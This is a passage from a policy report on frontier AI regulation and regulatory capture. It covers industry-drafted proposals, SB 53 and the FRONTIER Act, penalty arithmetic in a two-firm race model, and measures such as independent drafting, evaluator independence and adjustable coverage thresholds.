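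The leading company could therefore make its own practices the national standard, have friendly evaluators confirm that it complies, coordinate legally with its main rivals and stop the states from demanding more. Each step has some basis in what Anthropic proposed in 2026, and none requires anyone to lie. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than their regulators. Officials who realise how little they know turn for help to the companies they are supposed to regulate.

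The best reply to the charge that developers want limits for their own advantage is that SB 53's main duties apply to roughly five to eight companies, so they cannot keep a start-up out of the market. Start-ups dispute this, according to Lawfare, and say that exemptions based on revenue do not spare them the burden. They could be right if, for example, large customers demanded the same safety documents from every supplier. A legislature can find out by measuring what small firms spend to comply once a law is in force.

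The rules would also bind the companies that asked for them. If the law made developers wait before using a much better model for research, the wait would apply first to the company that built it, which in late 2026 was most likely to be Anthropic. Karpf could answer that a wait for everyone would extend Anthropic's lead. Both points are correct, so the rule would delay Anthropic and might also benefit it.

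A benefit to Anthropic does not make the rule bad. DuPont stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol, which still protected the ozone layer. To prove regulatory capture, Sacks would have to show that the public would be worse off. His argument about fixed costs does that only if the law covers small developers and costs them more than the protection is worth.

Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. Wei and colleagues question whether some are sincere, and cite Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, as one example. Under their definition, capture can also leave a country with no regulation at all. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang all wanted to leave safety largely to developers.

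The capture argument is therefore weak when applied to start-ups, but much stronger when applied to the October draft, which would have removed state rules and let developers choose their evaluators from an unlicensed pool. Those provisions are reasons to change a law's text rather than to have no law. Noah (2026) takes this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

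### How a sincere request can produce a weak law

A company that wants a strong law may ask for a weaker one because it thinks nothing else can pass. Bargaining in Congress, other companies' lobbying and the enforcing agency's limited budget can then weaken the proposal further.

Small concessions can together make a law fail. In the two-company game at the start of this report, a law makes both firms slow down only if the expected penalty is above 1. Suppose a company asks for a fine of 5 and enough inspectors to catch half of all violations, for an expected penalty of 2.5. If Congress halves either the fine or the chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to 1.25 and the law still works. If it halves both, the expected penalty falls to about 0.6 and both firms keep racing.

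The deadline for federal testing in OpenAI's June 2026 plan created a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the deadline made the requirement only as strong as the testing office's ability to keep up with every new frontier model.

A law can also regulate the wrong thing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than having no standard. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance, because each can rely on the other to meet its standard. This counts against IBM's proposal to regulate only the uses of AI, and against a similar 2023 proposal from France, Germany and Italy.

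*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a different model to the White House accord of September 2026. In this model, the accord does not slow the race because each company still decides how much of its computing power to spend on research. A law that required audits but left that decision to the companies would probably not slow it either. In the model's main case, competition for the prize accounts for more than nine tenths of the catastrophe risk that racing adds, so even excellent audits would leave the main cause in place.

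### What legislators can do

Legislators can write the first draft themselves, as Obernolte and Trahan did with the FRONTIER Act. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that the period before a draft exists may be the most important, because it determines how everyone frames the problem. Independent drafting requires technical staff, whom Wei and colleagues want governments to fund. But a former congressional staff member told them that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have the advantage, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Even with technical staff, legislators would do better to decide which harms they want to prevent and who must prove that a model is safe before asking companies how to measure safety.

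They can also make companies take positions that outsiders can check. A committee could send each developer the text of a bill and ask how the bill would change its next model, which clauses it wants removed and which state laws it wants Congress to override. If the committee published the answers and any drafts the companies had supplied, the public would not have to depend on leaks. Most of the experts in the interviews doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Birhane and colleagues draw stronger measures from the campaign against tobacco, including binding rules on contacts between government and industry.

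The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise coverage thresholds but not lower them, and they need to be able to do both. An agency could measure each year how much more efficient algorithms had become and lower the computing threshold to match. To avoid covering university laboratories and start-ups, the law could also apply only to developers that spend at least a set amount on AI. That would exempt some developers of cheap but dangerous models, so the law would also need to cover any developer whose model showed certain dangerous abilities in a test.

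Evaluators need protection from the companies they assess. The government could assign them, pay them from a levy on developers, and make them wait before taking a job at a company they had evaluated. Too long a wait would discourage the most knowledgeable people from becoming evaluators. Wei and colleagues make the same point about limits on moves between government and industry.

A regulator that kept AI companies at a distance would still face pressure from other groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, health workers and media companies, who may also try to influence a central agency. A regulator with broad powers could block useful products to protect those groups. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the agency restrict releases only because of catastrophic dangers and requiring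 it to publish the evidence for each decision.
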